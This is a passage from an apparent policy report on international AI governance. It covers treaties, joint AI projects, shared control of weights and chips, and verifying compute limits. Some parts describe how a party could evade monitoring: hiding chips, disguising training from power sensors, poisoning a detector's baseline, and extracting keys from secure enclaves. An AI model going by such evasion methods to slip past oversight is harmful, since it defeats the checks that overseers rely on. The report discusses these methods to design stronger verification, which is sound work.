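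The limits on algorithm research are the most intrusive part of the treaty, and probably the most necessary, because much of AI progress comes from better algorithms. Data centres are easier to detect because they use a lot of electricity, whereas two people can start work on a new algorithm at a whiteboard. Governments would therefore have to watch individual researchers and decide which mathematics they may publish. Much ordinary research also makes AI more efficient, because customers want cheaper AI. A definition of restricted research broad enough to stop this progress could also stop a lot of harmless computer science.

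A permanent technical body, controlled by the member governments, would keep the register of chips, inspect facilities and adjust the definitions as technology changes. This is a broader role than most inspectorates have, because its experts would in effect be writing parts of the law. Governments might reasonably want a veto over changes to the thresholds, but a veto could keep an outdated cap in place for years, as the IMF's members have found with quotas.

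Governments would also face a political choice about when such a treaty should take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. If the two leading AI powers formed a coalition first and admitted others later, dozens of other governments could not block it from starting. But both powers would have to join at the start, and other countries may resent rules that two rivals wrote for everyone.

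MIRI's researchers thought in 2025 that the draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but that progress in AI might later undermine it. They conceded that the political will to adopt it did not exist. After a year of rapid progress, the technical claim is less certain, because a treaty that preserves existing AI would now preserve 2026 models that do much of the research at Anthropic. Governments adopting the draft today would have to decide whether those models may keep doing research.

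### Certifying countries instead

A lighter proposal relies on trade to spread safety rules. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) suggest that states create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for oversight and certify countries that meet them. The organisation would check whether each government has adequate rules for its developers and enforces them, but would not inspect or license companies itself.

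States would enforce certification by prohibiting imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to sell AI chips and other specialised inputs to uncertified countries. Certification could require countries to adopt both restrictions, so a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would lose its own certificate.

Civil aviation works partly in this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator decided that Mexico's supervision fell short of those standards, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the regulator restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. Because the airlines were restricted for their government's failings, not necessarily their own, they had a strong reason to press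 it to improve.

This arrangement is less intrusive than MIRI's draft and can begin with fewer countries. Each government keeps control of its own inspections and secrets, and it joins to protect its exports. The standards could start with a modest requirement, such as testing whether AI models help with biological weapons, and become stricter as governments come to agree about the risks.

However, the trade restriction is harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. Customs officers can identify an aircraft's airline, but they can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. As AI spreads through the economy, nearly every product will be made partly with AI, and the rule will come close to a ban on all trade with the country. Governments would hesitate to impose that on a small supplier, let alone on China or the United States. The scheme therefore puts the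 most pressure on medium-sized countries that might offer a refuge to careless developers, and the least on the two countries where almost all frontier developers work.

It also covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory could train a dangerous model in a fully certified country. MIRI's draft has no such exception, because its chip limit applies regardless of who owns the chips. It might be sensible to combine a US-Chinese agreement on the largest training runs with certification to prevent developers from moving elsewhere. Because the US and China lead in AI, certification without their agreement would change little at the frontier.

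### Why a treaty is unlikely soon

China's stated objections are mainly about unequal terms. At the United Nations in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for equal decision-making and for protecting "the rights of all countries to develop AI", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). A slowdown that froze the American lead would conflict with this principle. Beijing also called the new limits on renting chips "economic coercion", WPXI reported. A Chinese official could fairly ask why China should slow down alongside a country that is trying to hold it back. These objections don't reject a slowdown on equal terms, but Xi's call for human control isn't an endorsement of one.

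The American refusal is more direct. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins" on the same day he announced joint guardrails. It also quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If Cui is right, the United States would accept an incident channel and perhaps common tests, but not a limit on how fast it develops AI.

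Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines and limits on releases could come only after a gradual process restores a minimum of trust. Others doubt that the talks are making progress. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, said after Shenzhen that three summits had served China's goal "to keep dragging things out and keep talking".

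American law adds an obstacle, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president can usually drop it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and China would be slow to move its chips into monitored facilities in return for a promise that might last only until then.

Some evidence points the other way. Within eight weeks, Trump went from refusing to slow down to promising joint guardrails. Chan also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, so the boasts about winning may have helped. And fear can speed up diplomacy. Less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

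The parties to the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty could act quickly partly because their diplomats had been negotiating since 1958 and had already worked through the technical disputes. That is a good reason to argue now about how to define an incident or a large training run, even if nobody will sign anything soon. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on inspections.

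## How can several parties control one model or data centre?

In a test ban or a joint pause, each party keeps control of its own equipment, so the others have to inspect it or trust it. Rivals could instead set up a model or data centre so that none of them can run it alone.

The parties could share ownership of a project, so that a joint board decides what to train. They could share custody of the model weights, so that no party can open the file alone. Or they could share permission to use chips, so that a data centre stops unless several parties keep approving its work. Shared ownership doesn't guarantee shared custody or shared permission. If Ash and Birch jointly own a model but the only copy is on Ash's servers, Ash can run it whatever the board decides.

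### Who would own a joint AI project?

One model for a joint project is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. It takes only public money, and each member country sends one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European AI laboratory that would cost €30 to €35 billion over its first three years, mostly for data centres. Companies could help pay for it, but only governments would vote. For comparison, Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

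The research organisation Forethought prefers the satellite organisation Intelsat as a model. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's first years, when the United States had 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, 8.5% was enough after 60 days of disagreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In return for these favourable terms, the United States had to promise to renegotiate them, and it lost its majority in 1973.

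Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this to AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. The United States would own 52% of the project, and eight other founding countries would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that refrain from frontier training, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Most questions would be decided by simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight to agree.

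The founders' consent matters because the United States could win a two-thirds vote alone. Companies can buy shares but can't vote them, so if they bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. The draft treaty attached to the proposal mentions only the two-thirds vote, so it might not restrain the United States.

The most restrictive of these proposals is to have a single developer. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that member states ban all large training runs except those in one highly secure facility. MAGIC would first try to build safe versions of existing models, and would stop if it couldn't prove them safe. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, would let work proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe,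 which leaves open what happens if they disagree.

| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The EU, member governments and some companies | Shareholders, in proportion to their shares | Member states, by no stated formula |
| Who votes | Member governments, partly by investment | Countries, by shareholding | Not specified |
| Who may use the results | Anyone, for safe models; licensed firms or paying customers, for riskier ones | Members, and other countries that refrain from frontier training | All member states |
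| What happens to private developers | They carry on | Some win contracts; others need approval for frontier training | They may not train above 10^24 operations |

CERN for AI would add a competitor and leave every existing developer free to race. The other two projects would end the race among their members, which could make it much easier to slow down at a dangerous moment. But they would also concentrate power, which Forethought lists among its main hesitations, and a single theft or bad decision would do more harm. Forethought's project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to build a big lead that would let it pause later. If it is unlikely to pause, the larger runs are a serious drawback.

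The thresholds are also out of date. Forethought's draft requires approval only above 10^27 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26, according to Jared Kaplan's December disclosure, so the company could have built them outside the project without approval. The draft does allow the project to change the threshold.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments have seriously discussed joint ownership of a dangerous technology before. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that this would make inspection easier, because if only the authority may run a dangerous plant, any other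 such plant is an obvious violation. MAGIC would make inspection easier for the same reason.

Baruch insisted that a country that broke the agreement must not be able to veto its own punishment in the Security Council. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a proposal that kept the veto.

They also disagreed about who should go first. Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to submit to foreign control while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. Gromyko wanted a ban that would "provide for destruction of existing stores", according to a telegram from the American diplomat Smith (1946). The United States would then have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether others were building them.

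At the end of 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for its report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

The dispute over the veto may have mattered less than Baruch thought. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. Better drafting might not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

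The Americans had their own reason not to hurry. Leslie Groves, who had run their atomic bomb project, usually estimated that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build its own bomb, but it took four. A country that overestimates its lead sees little reason to share control while it still has something to offer, and the same could happen with AI.

The parties can more easily settle who goes first if they give up control in matched steps. Two AI developers could each place a tenth of their chips under joint control every month, so that neither would ever be more than one step ahead of the other in giving up control. Matched steps would have been harder in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs to give up.

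Joint ownership also depends on the country that hosts the equipment. Baruch warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. A government that seized an AI data centre could run the model there the same day.

### Dividing the key

One defence is to encrypt the weights and split the key among the parties. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number among n people so that any k of them can recover it, but a smaller group learns nothing about it.

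Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar have encrypted a model with the key 42 and want any two of them to be able to recover it. They use only the numbers from 0 to 96, and after 96 they start again at 0, as a clock does after 12. A computer picks a random number, 71. It adds this to the key once for Ash, twice for Birch and three times for Cedar, and takes away 97 as often as necessary:

- Ash gets 42 + 71 = 113, which becomes 16.
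- Birch gets 42 + 142 = 184, which becomes 87.
- Cedar gets 42 + 213 = 255, which becomes 61.

The computer then erases the key and the random number. If Ash and Birch later agree to open the model, they subtract Ash's share from Birch's and get 87 − 16 = 71, the random number. Ash's share minus 71 is −55, and adding 97 gives 42, the key. Birch and Cedar, or Ash and Cedar, can recover the key in much the same way.

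Ash learns nothing about the key from 16 alone, because for every possible key there is one random number that would have produced that share. To require three holders instead of two, the computer multiplies a second random number by 1 for Ash, 4 for Birch and 9 for Cedar, and adds the result to each holder's share. Real keys are nearly 80 digits long, which is too long to guess.

If one party loses its share, the others can still open the model. If two lose theirs, nobody can ever open it again.

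Secret sharing protects the weights only until the parties use the model. Ash and Birch then have to put the key together on some computer, which will contain readable weights. Whoever controls that computer can copy the weights and use the copy without a key, so Birch can't withdraw its consent afterwards. Secret sharing therefore suits a backup or a retired model much better than a model in daily use.

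Forethought would give each founding country part of the encrypted weights, if this is technically feasible, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. It would protect stored copies of the weights, but not a model already running in an American data centre when the takeover began.

### A key that never leaves its box

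Several people can control the use of a secret without any of them getting hold of it, as they do with the internet's root key. The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and digital signatures let computers detect forged translations. Trust in all these signatures depends on a single root key. Anyone who copied it could make forgeries look genuine.

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) usually brings the key into use four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*. Trusted members of the internet community from different countries serve as "crypto officers". A ceremony works as follows:

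1. An employee, the ceremony administrator, enters the ceremony room and the safe room, always with a witness.
2. Each officer's credential is in a deposit box that opens only with two keys, one from the administrator and one from the officer, as IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) requires.
3. Three of the seven officers' credentials activate the device that holds the root key, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*.
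4. The device signs the working keys that will protect the root for a three-month period. The root key itself stays inside.

LACNIC's *DNS root key signing*, written by a participating officer, reports that four officers took part in the April 2025 ceremony. Only three were needed, so one officer's illness would not have stopped it. IANA also works well ahead, so when a safe failed to open in February 2020 and delayed the ceremony by a few days, internet users noticed nothing.

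An AI protocol could copy the use of witnesses, spare officers and early signing. The use of a sealed device is harder to copy, because the root key is a short number that signs a few small files, while a frontier model runs on thousands of chips all day. The officers can also read exactly what they are about to sign, whereas parties that unlock a model can't know in advance everything it will do.

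### Dividing the model itself

Another approach is never to combine the weights. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018) wanted to require every party's consent each time anyone trains or runs the model. Cryptography can do this by computing on encrypted or divided numbers, but it was too slow. One method multiplied the computing work by more than 24 and another by more than 1,000, so a month of training would have taken over two years or over 80 years, respectively.

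Martic and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed splitting the model by layers, the successive stages through which it processes data. Suppose Ash holds the first layer and Birch holds the rest. In each step of training:

1. Ash runs the data through its layer and sends the result to Birch.
2. Birch runs that result through the remaining layers and measures the error.
3. Birch works backwards through its layers to find out how to correct them, and sends Ash the information it needs to correct the first one.
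4. Ash corrects its own layer.

Either party can stop the model by refusing to take part, and neither sees the other's weights. The extra computing is minimal, but the two have to exchange data constantly. A language model writes one short piece of text at a time, and each piece must pass through every layer. If a round trip between Ash and Birch takes a tenth of a second, a reply of 1,000 pieces takes an extra 100 seconds. The parties could serve many users at once, but that would not shorten each user's wait.

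Splitting is also less secure than encryption, because Birch can try to replace Ash's layer by training a new one. Martic and colleagues measured the cost of doing this as a fraction of the cost of training the whole model. If that fraction is 0.1, Birch could spend $100 million to complete a stolen model that cost $1 billion to train.

Martic and colleagues removed layers from image-recognition models and from agents that played video games, then retrained them. The game-playing agents were harder to complete, partly because a thief would lack the right experience to train them on. The location of the missing weights mattered more than their number. Residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to what it receives, were among the easier models to complete. Today's large language models are also built this way, which is discouraging, though the models in the experiments were tiny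 by comparison. The results are also upper limits on the effort a thief would need, since the researchers expected that much faster methods exist.

Later work has considered secure hardware, which would keep the weights readable only inside a protected area of the chip. The machine's owner could then run the model but not read its weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still described shared control by this method as hypothetical. Nvidia has sold AI chips with this kind of protection since the H100, but the protection was designed to keep customers' data from cloud companies. Getting rival states to rely on it is much harder.

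### Chips that need a licence

Even perfect custody of one model wouldn't stop a party from training another. To prevent that, the parties would have to share control of the chips.

In April 2025 a British government research agency published reports it had commissioned on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, give an overview of the system, including how developers might adopt it and its limits. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small supervising processor that watches every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could enforce rules that several parties had agreed on. (It could also report what the chip had done, which would help with verification.)

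One such rule is a licence. In a simple version for Ash, Birch and Cedar, each company has a private key for signing, and every chip contains the matching public keys, which can check a signature but not make one. Ash asks for a licence to run its chips for 30 days, and Birch and Cedar sign it. The supervisor checks the two signatures, starts counting, and stops the chip when the time runs out unless a new licence has arrived. Ash must ask again every month, so Birch and Cedar can change their minds, unlike the holders in secret sharing.

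| Technique | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Dividing a key among several holders | In everyday use |
| A sealed device that several people must activate | In use for the internet's root key since 2010 |
| Splitting a model between parties | Experiments on small models |
| AI chips with a protected area | On sale, but not designed for rivals who share a model |
| AI chips that need licences from several parties | A design on paper in 2025 |

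*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends working on simpler licensing in parallel. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the controls into new chips, adding them to existing ones, or changing only the firmware or software. A firmware change could reach existing chips soonest but would probably be the easiest to undo.

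Tampering is the most obvious risk, because the party with a reason to break the lock has the chip in its own building for years. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that they could extract secret keys from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD processors by placing a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. The attack, called TEE.fail, needs physical access, which Ash would have. The chip could be kept in an enclosure that destroys its keys when opened, but a faulty sensor might then ruin a $30,000 chip.

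The signers can also abuse their power. Birch might refuse to sign until Ash dropped a product. If American companies held most of the keys, a Chinese buyer would reasonably believe that they could shut down its chips. The parties could reduce both dangers by requiring licences only for large training clusters and letting the chips do small jobs without a licence. Hospitals that depend on an existing model could then keep using it during a dispute.

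Accidental shutdowns are a further risk. Suppose each of three signers has a 1% chance of being out of action when a monthly licence is due. If all three must sign, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year is 30%. If any two are enough, it is about 0.4%. Longer licences would cause fewer accidental shutdowns but would make a deliberate stop slower. If Birch and Cedar see an alarming result the day after they sign a 30-day licence, they have to wait 29 more days for it to expire, unless the chips also have an emergency switch.

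Forethought's plan includes switches that the leaders of all nine founding countries could use to shut down the project's data centres. But if any one country can use its switch alone, a hacker would only need to break into the least protected of the nine to shut the data centres down.

### The two-key missiles

The United States and Britain shared control of nuclear missiles for several years, and their experience shows how much control depends on who is physically present at the equipment. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States stationed 60 Thor missiles in Britain. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how British crews operated the missiles while American officers had custody of the warheads.

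A launch order had to come through two chains of command, one from the American Strategic Air Command and one from the British Air Ministry. The crew checked the equipment, raised the missile and fuelled it, which took most of the 15-minute countdown. Once authenticated codes had arrived, one officer used the British key to start the launch sequence and another used the American key to arm the warhead.

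The locks were not as good as the procedure. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers then fixed the fault in all the missiles. One launch officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than exploit them.

The two vetoes were also unequal. Each launch involved only one American serviceman among a British crew. Twigge and Scott think the British may have been able to arm a missile without American consent, but find it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have launched one without the British. A joint AI data centre would have the same problem if the host country supplied nearly all the staff. The other parties should have enough of their own people on site to notice if someone tampered with the locks.

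The arrangement also became weaker as the governments wanted the missiles ready faster. At first they planned to store the warheads separately, which would have required 24 to 57 hours of preparation. In May 1960 they decided to fit the warheads permanently so that the missiles could be ready in 15 minutes. An official pointed out to the Secretary of State that American custody then amounted to little more than one of the two keys. AI developers would feel similar pressure. Keeping weights encrypted until several parties agree is safest, but customers and researchers want immediate answers, so the parties would probably leave the weights decrypted.

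Separate chains of command, different keys for different steps and regular attempts to defeat the locks would all work for AI, but withdrawing consent would be less final than it was for nuclear weapons. When the Thor agreement ended in 1963, the United States could take its warheads home, leaving Britain with none of them. A party that leaves a joint AI project can't be sure that its partners have deleted every copy of the weights.

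The closest equivalent would be to encrypt the weights so that only sealed chips with a current licence can decrypt them, which would combine custody with permission. A stolen file would then be useless on ordinary chips, and every copy would stop working when the licence ran out. But every sealed chip that runs the model must be able to decrypt the weights, so a thief who broke open just one could release them permanently, whereas breaking the lock on one Thor would have given someone only that missile.

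## How can the parties check each other?

Locks on chips and weights restrict only the equipment that has them. If Ash, Birch and Cedar agree to stop large training runs, each must also convince the others that it isn't training a model on chips they don't know about.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this task into two claims. The parties must show that they use their declared computing as they say they do, and that nobody has large amounts of undeclared computing. A party could make these claims false in four ways:

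- It describes a job falsely, for example by reporting a training run as customer service.
- It describes a job truthfully and hopes nobody notices that the job breaks a rule.
- It runs a secret job on chips that it has declared.
- It runs a secret job on chips that it has hidden.

Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Ash can show what a declared chip did by opening its records, but no records can show that Ash has no secret data centre. Inspectors can only search for one, and finding nothing could mean that Ash has hidden it well.

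A party that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so Baker and colleagues judge a set of checks by its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of false descriptions but only 30% of hidden data centres, a careful cheat would hide a data centre and face about a 30% chance of being caught. Yet *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they give more attention to chips already under supervision than to finding the rest.

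| Method | What it can detect | What it may expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and supply-chain records | New chips that never reach a declared site | How much computing each owner has | Could start now for new chips |
| Power and satellite observation | Large data centres | Little, because it needs no access | In use |
| Inspections | Missing chips and unlisted equipment | Security arrangements, military work | Routine in other treaties, untried for AI |
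| Sampled re-running of training | False accounts of a training run | Weights, data and code, unless a sealed facility does the work | Pilot |
| Monitoring devices | Forbidden work on known chips | At least when and how hard the chips work | Small tests and pilots |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that enough people know about | Whatever those people know | Ready, but with uncertain results |
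| Embedded evaluators | Violations inside a company that lets them in | Research plans and unreleased models | Starting, but without reports to rivals |

### Finding chips that nobody declared

Chips are easier for governments to track than algorithms or data because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. A registry could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to control new chips today, since governments could halt production at a handful of plants if tracking failed.

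Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. It had found the buildings that house only 15% of the 20.2 million, but it looked only for large sites.

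A party could cheat with a very small share of these chips. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, about 32,000 of them, or 0.16% of the world's stock, could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. An owner might obtain them by reporting working chips as scrap or by arranging for shipments to disappear. A party could also avoid a registry by using consumer graphics cards. The best are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), but registering every gamer's computer would be much more work.

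A chip registry reveals less than most other checks. Baker and colleagues note that a list of chips is less useful to a competitor than a developer's weights or code, which are its main assets.

Satellites can help find data centres that are missing from the registry, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection is reliable only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Our cheat with 32,000 chips would exceed this limit at a single site, but not if it spread them over four or five. Training across several sites used to be inefficient, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that it will soon be almost as efficient as training at one. A cheat could also put the chips inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. Electricity records might show an increase in use, but not its cause.

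Inspectors can enter sites to compare serial numbers with the registry, look for unlisted cables and ask why a warehouse needs so much cooling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, combines visits with accounts of nuclear material, cameras, satellite pictures and environmental samples. AI has no equivalent of those samples. Enriching uranium can leave particles that a laboratory identifies years later, but a chip whose memory has been erased looks the same whatever model it trained. AI inspectors therefore have to find the chips or detect them while they are running.

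### Checking what known chips do

A party could use its declared chips for work it doesn't report. Suppose Ash declares 10,000 H100s, and its reported jobs account for 80% of what the chips could have done in 90 days. A secret run using the other 20% would come to about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Ash may say that the chips were idle, and a power meter could help confirm this.

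Much of the later work on such checks builds on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from DeepMind. Shavit's system has four steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to show how it produced those weights.
3. An inspector retrieves some snapshots and checks that the developer's account leads to them.
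4. Governments monitor the chip supply, so that nobody can collect a large number of chips outside the system.

The inspector can check the account by repeating part of the work. Suppose Ash divides a training run into 1,000 stretches and saves the model at the end of each. The inspector picks 30 stretches at random, runs the same code on the same data, and sees whether the result matches the next saved model. This takes 3% of the original computing. If Ash invented a tenth of the stretches, the inspector has a 96% chance of picking at least one invented stretch. If Ash invented only one in a hundred, the chance is 26%.

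Two chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the inspector has to allow a small margin, and a cheat can try to hide work inside it. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data that a developer has designed to pass the re-run while concealing something else.

Re-running a developer's computations would normally show the inspector its weights, data and code. To avoid this, Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. While Ash's chips work, a device records a short digital fingerprint of the data they use. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the fingerprint, but even a small change to the data would produce a different one. Ash later encrypts the data and sends it to the neutral centre, where computers confirm that it matches the fingerprint, run the agreed tests and release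 only the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect such fingerprints for all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. Finding hidden clusters would require other methods.

The recording device could be part of the AI chip or separate from it. Baker and colleagues think features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. (Similar hardware could also enforce the chip licences described earlier.) But a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American chip designer, and Harack and colleagues say that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. New chips would also take years to replace the old ones.

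External devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, while a sensor measures something physical, such as electric current. Both can use older, simpler components that each side can inspect, and Harack and colleagues think they might be developed and installed within months if people focused on the work. The drawback of a tap is that it handles the data a spy would want.

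### What the 2026 tests found

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program learned what the current looked like during permitted work, when the chip was either idle or running a trained model to answer requests, and raised an alarm at anything else.

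Kimpson then hid training among the permitted work in 188 episodes lasting between five seconds and four minutes. The program had been given no examples of training, but it detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson also cites two other tests from 2026, which used programs that had learned from examples of forbidden work. These identified training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but against some unfamiliar disguises one detected only 43% of cases and the other as few as 48%. An additional check raised the second program's detection rate to at least 98%.

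The weak point of Kimpson's method is the initial recording of permitted work. If an operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program can come to treat training as normal. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the program no longer detected any training disguised in one particular way, and nothing warned the inspector of a fault. Testing the program with ordinary training wouldn't have revealed the fault, because that still raised an alarm. Inspectors would therefore need complete control of the chips during the recording.

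The test also used a small model, with 168 million weights, whereas frontier models are thousands of times larger. Nobody adjusted the disguises to beat this particular program. At Kimpson's rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them by responding only when hundreds of chips raised an alarm together, as they would in a large training run, but nobody has yet shown how well this works.

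Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two larger pilots that engineers are building. Amodo, the hardware firm that hosted Kimpson's chip, is combining network taps with re-running computations on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's arrangement is the better model, because a company that tests its own equipment has a reason to stop testing early.

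In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get round the technical checks until much more research was complete. The 2026 results make five years look reasonable, and perhaps a little long for current sensors, but they don't make hidden chips any easier to find.

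### What people can reveal

A secret data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them may talk. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is 87% if 200 people know, but 18% if only 20 do. AI agents that do the work of engineers weaken this check, because a secret project then needs fewer people.

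Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the most readily available checks, because neither needs new technology. These checks would let staff report narrowly defined violations in private and protect them from a government that wanted to silence them. That protection is difficult to provide, since an engineer at a military laboratory may face prison for speaking to a foreign inspector. A state can also choose loyal staff for interviews or rehearse their answers. Inspectors can ask several people the same questions separately and look for contradictions, although honest people also remember things differently.

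Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, which are features inside chips, network taps, external sensors, the work of national intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers. A fully developed layer should be able to verify compliance alone, so the layers back each other up. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5% chance. But a government could defeat interviews, whistleblowers and network taps at once by hiding a laboratory inside a closed military base, and the 87.5% figure would then be much too high.

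Intelligence agencies can check the other side without its permission. But an agency that catches a violation may be unable to prove it to the other members without revealing its source.

Embedded evaluators have better access than any of these, as long as the company cooperates. Amodei calls them the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. METR's review of Anthropic in autumn 2026 gives some idea of what they could achieve. The review was separate from the company's new evaluator programme, but METR had about 11 weeks to study internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and to interview staff. It found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid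 slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration.

But Anthropic could redact METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is fair, but the redactions mean that rivals must rely on METR's judgement. For a joint protocol, Birch and Cedar would need either their own evaluators inside Ash or a say in choosing the shared ones.

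Evaluators can also miss a forbidden project if a company moves it to an affiliate or a state runs it without telling the company. In China, evaluators would also need new rules. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that regulators there can examine training data and algorithms, but current law gives no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory during development.

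### A cap that has to keep falling

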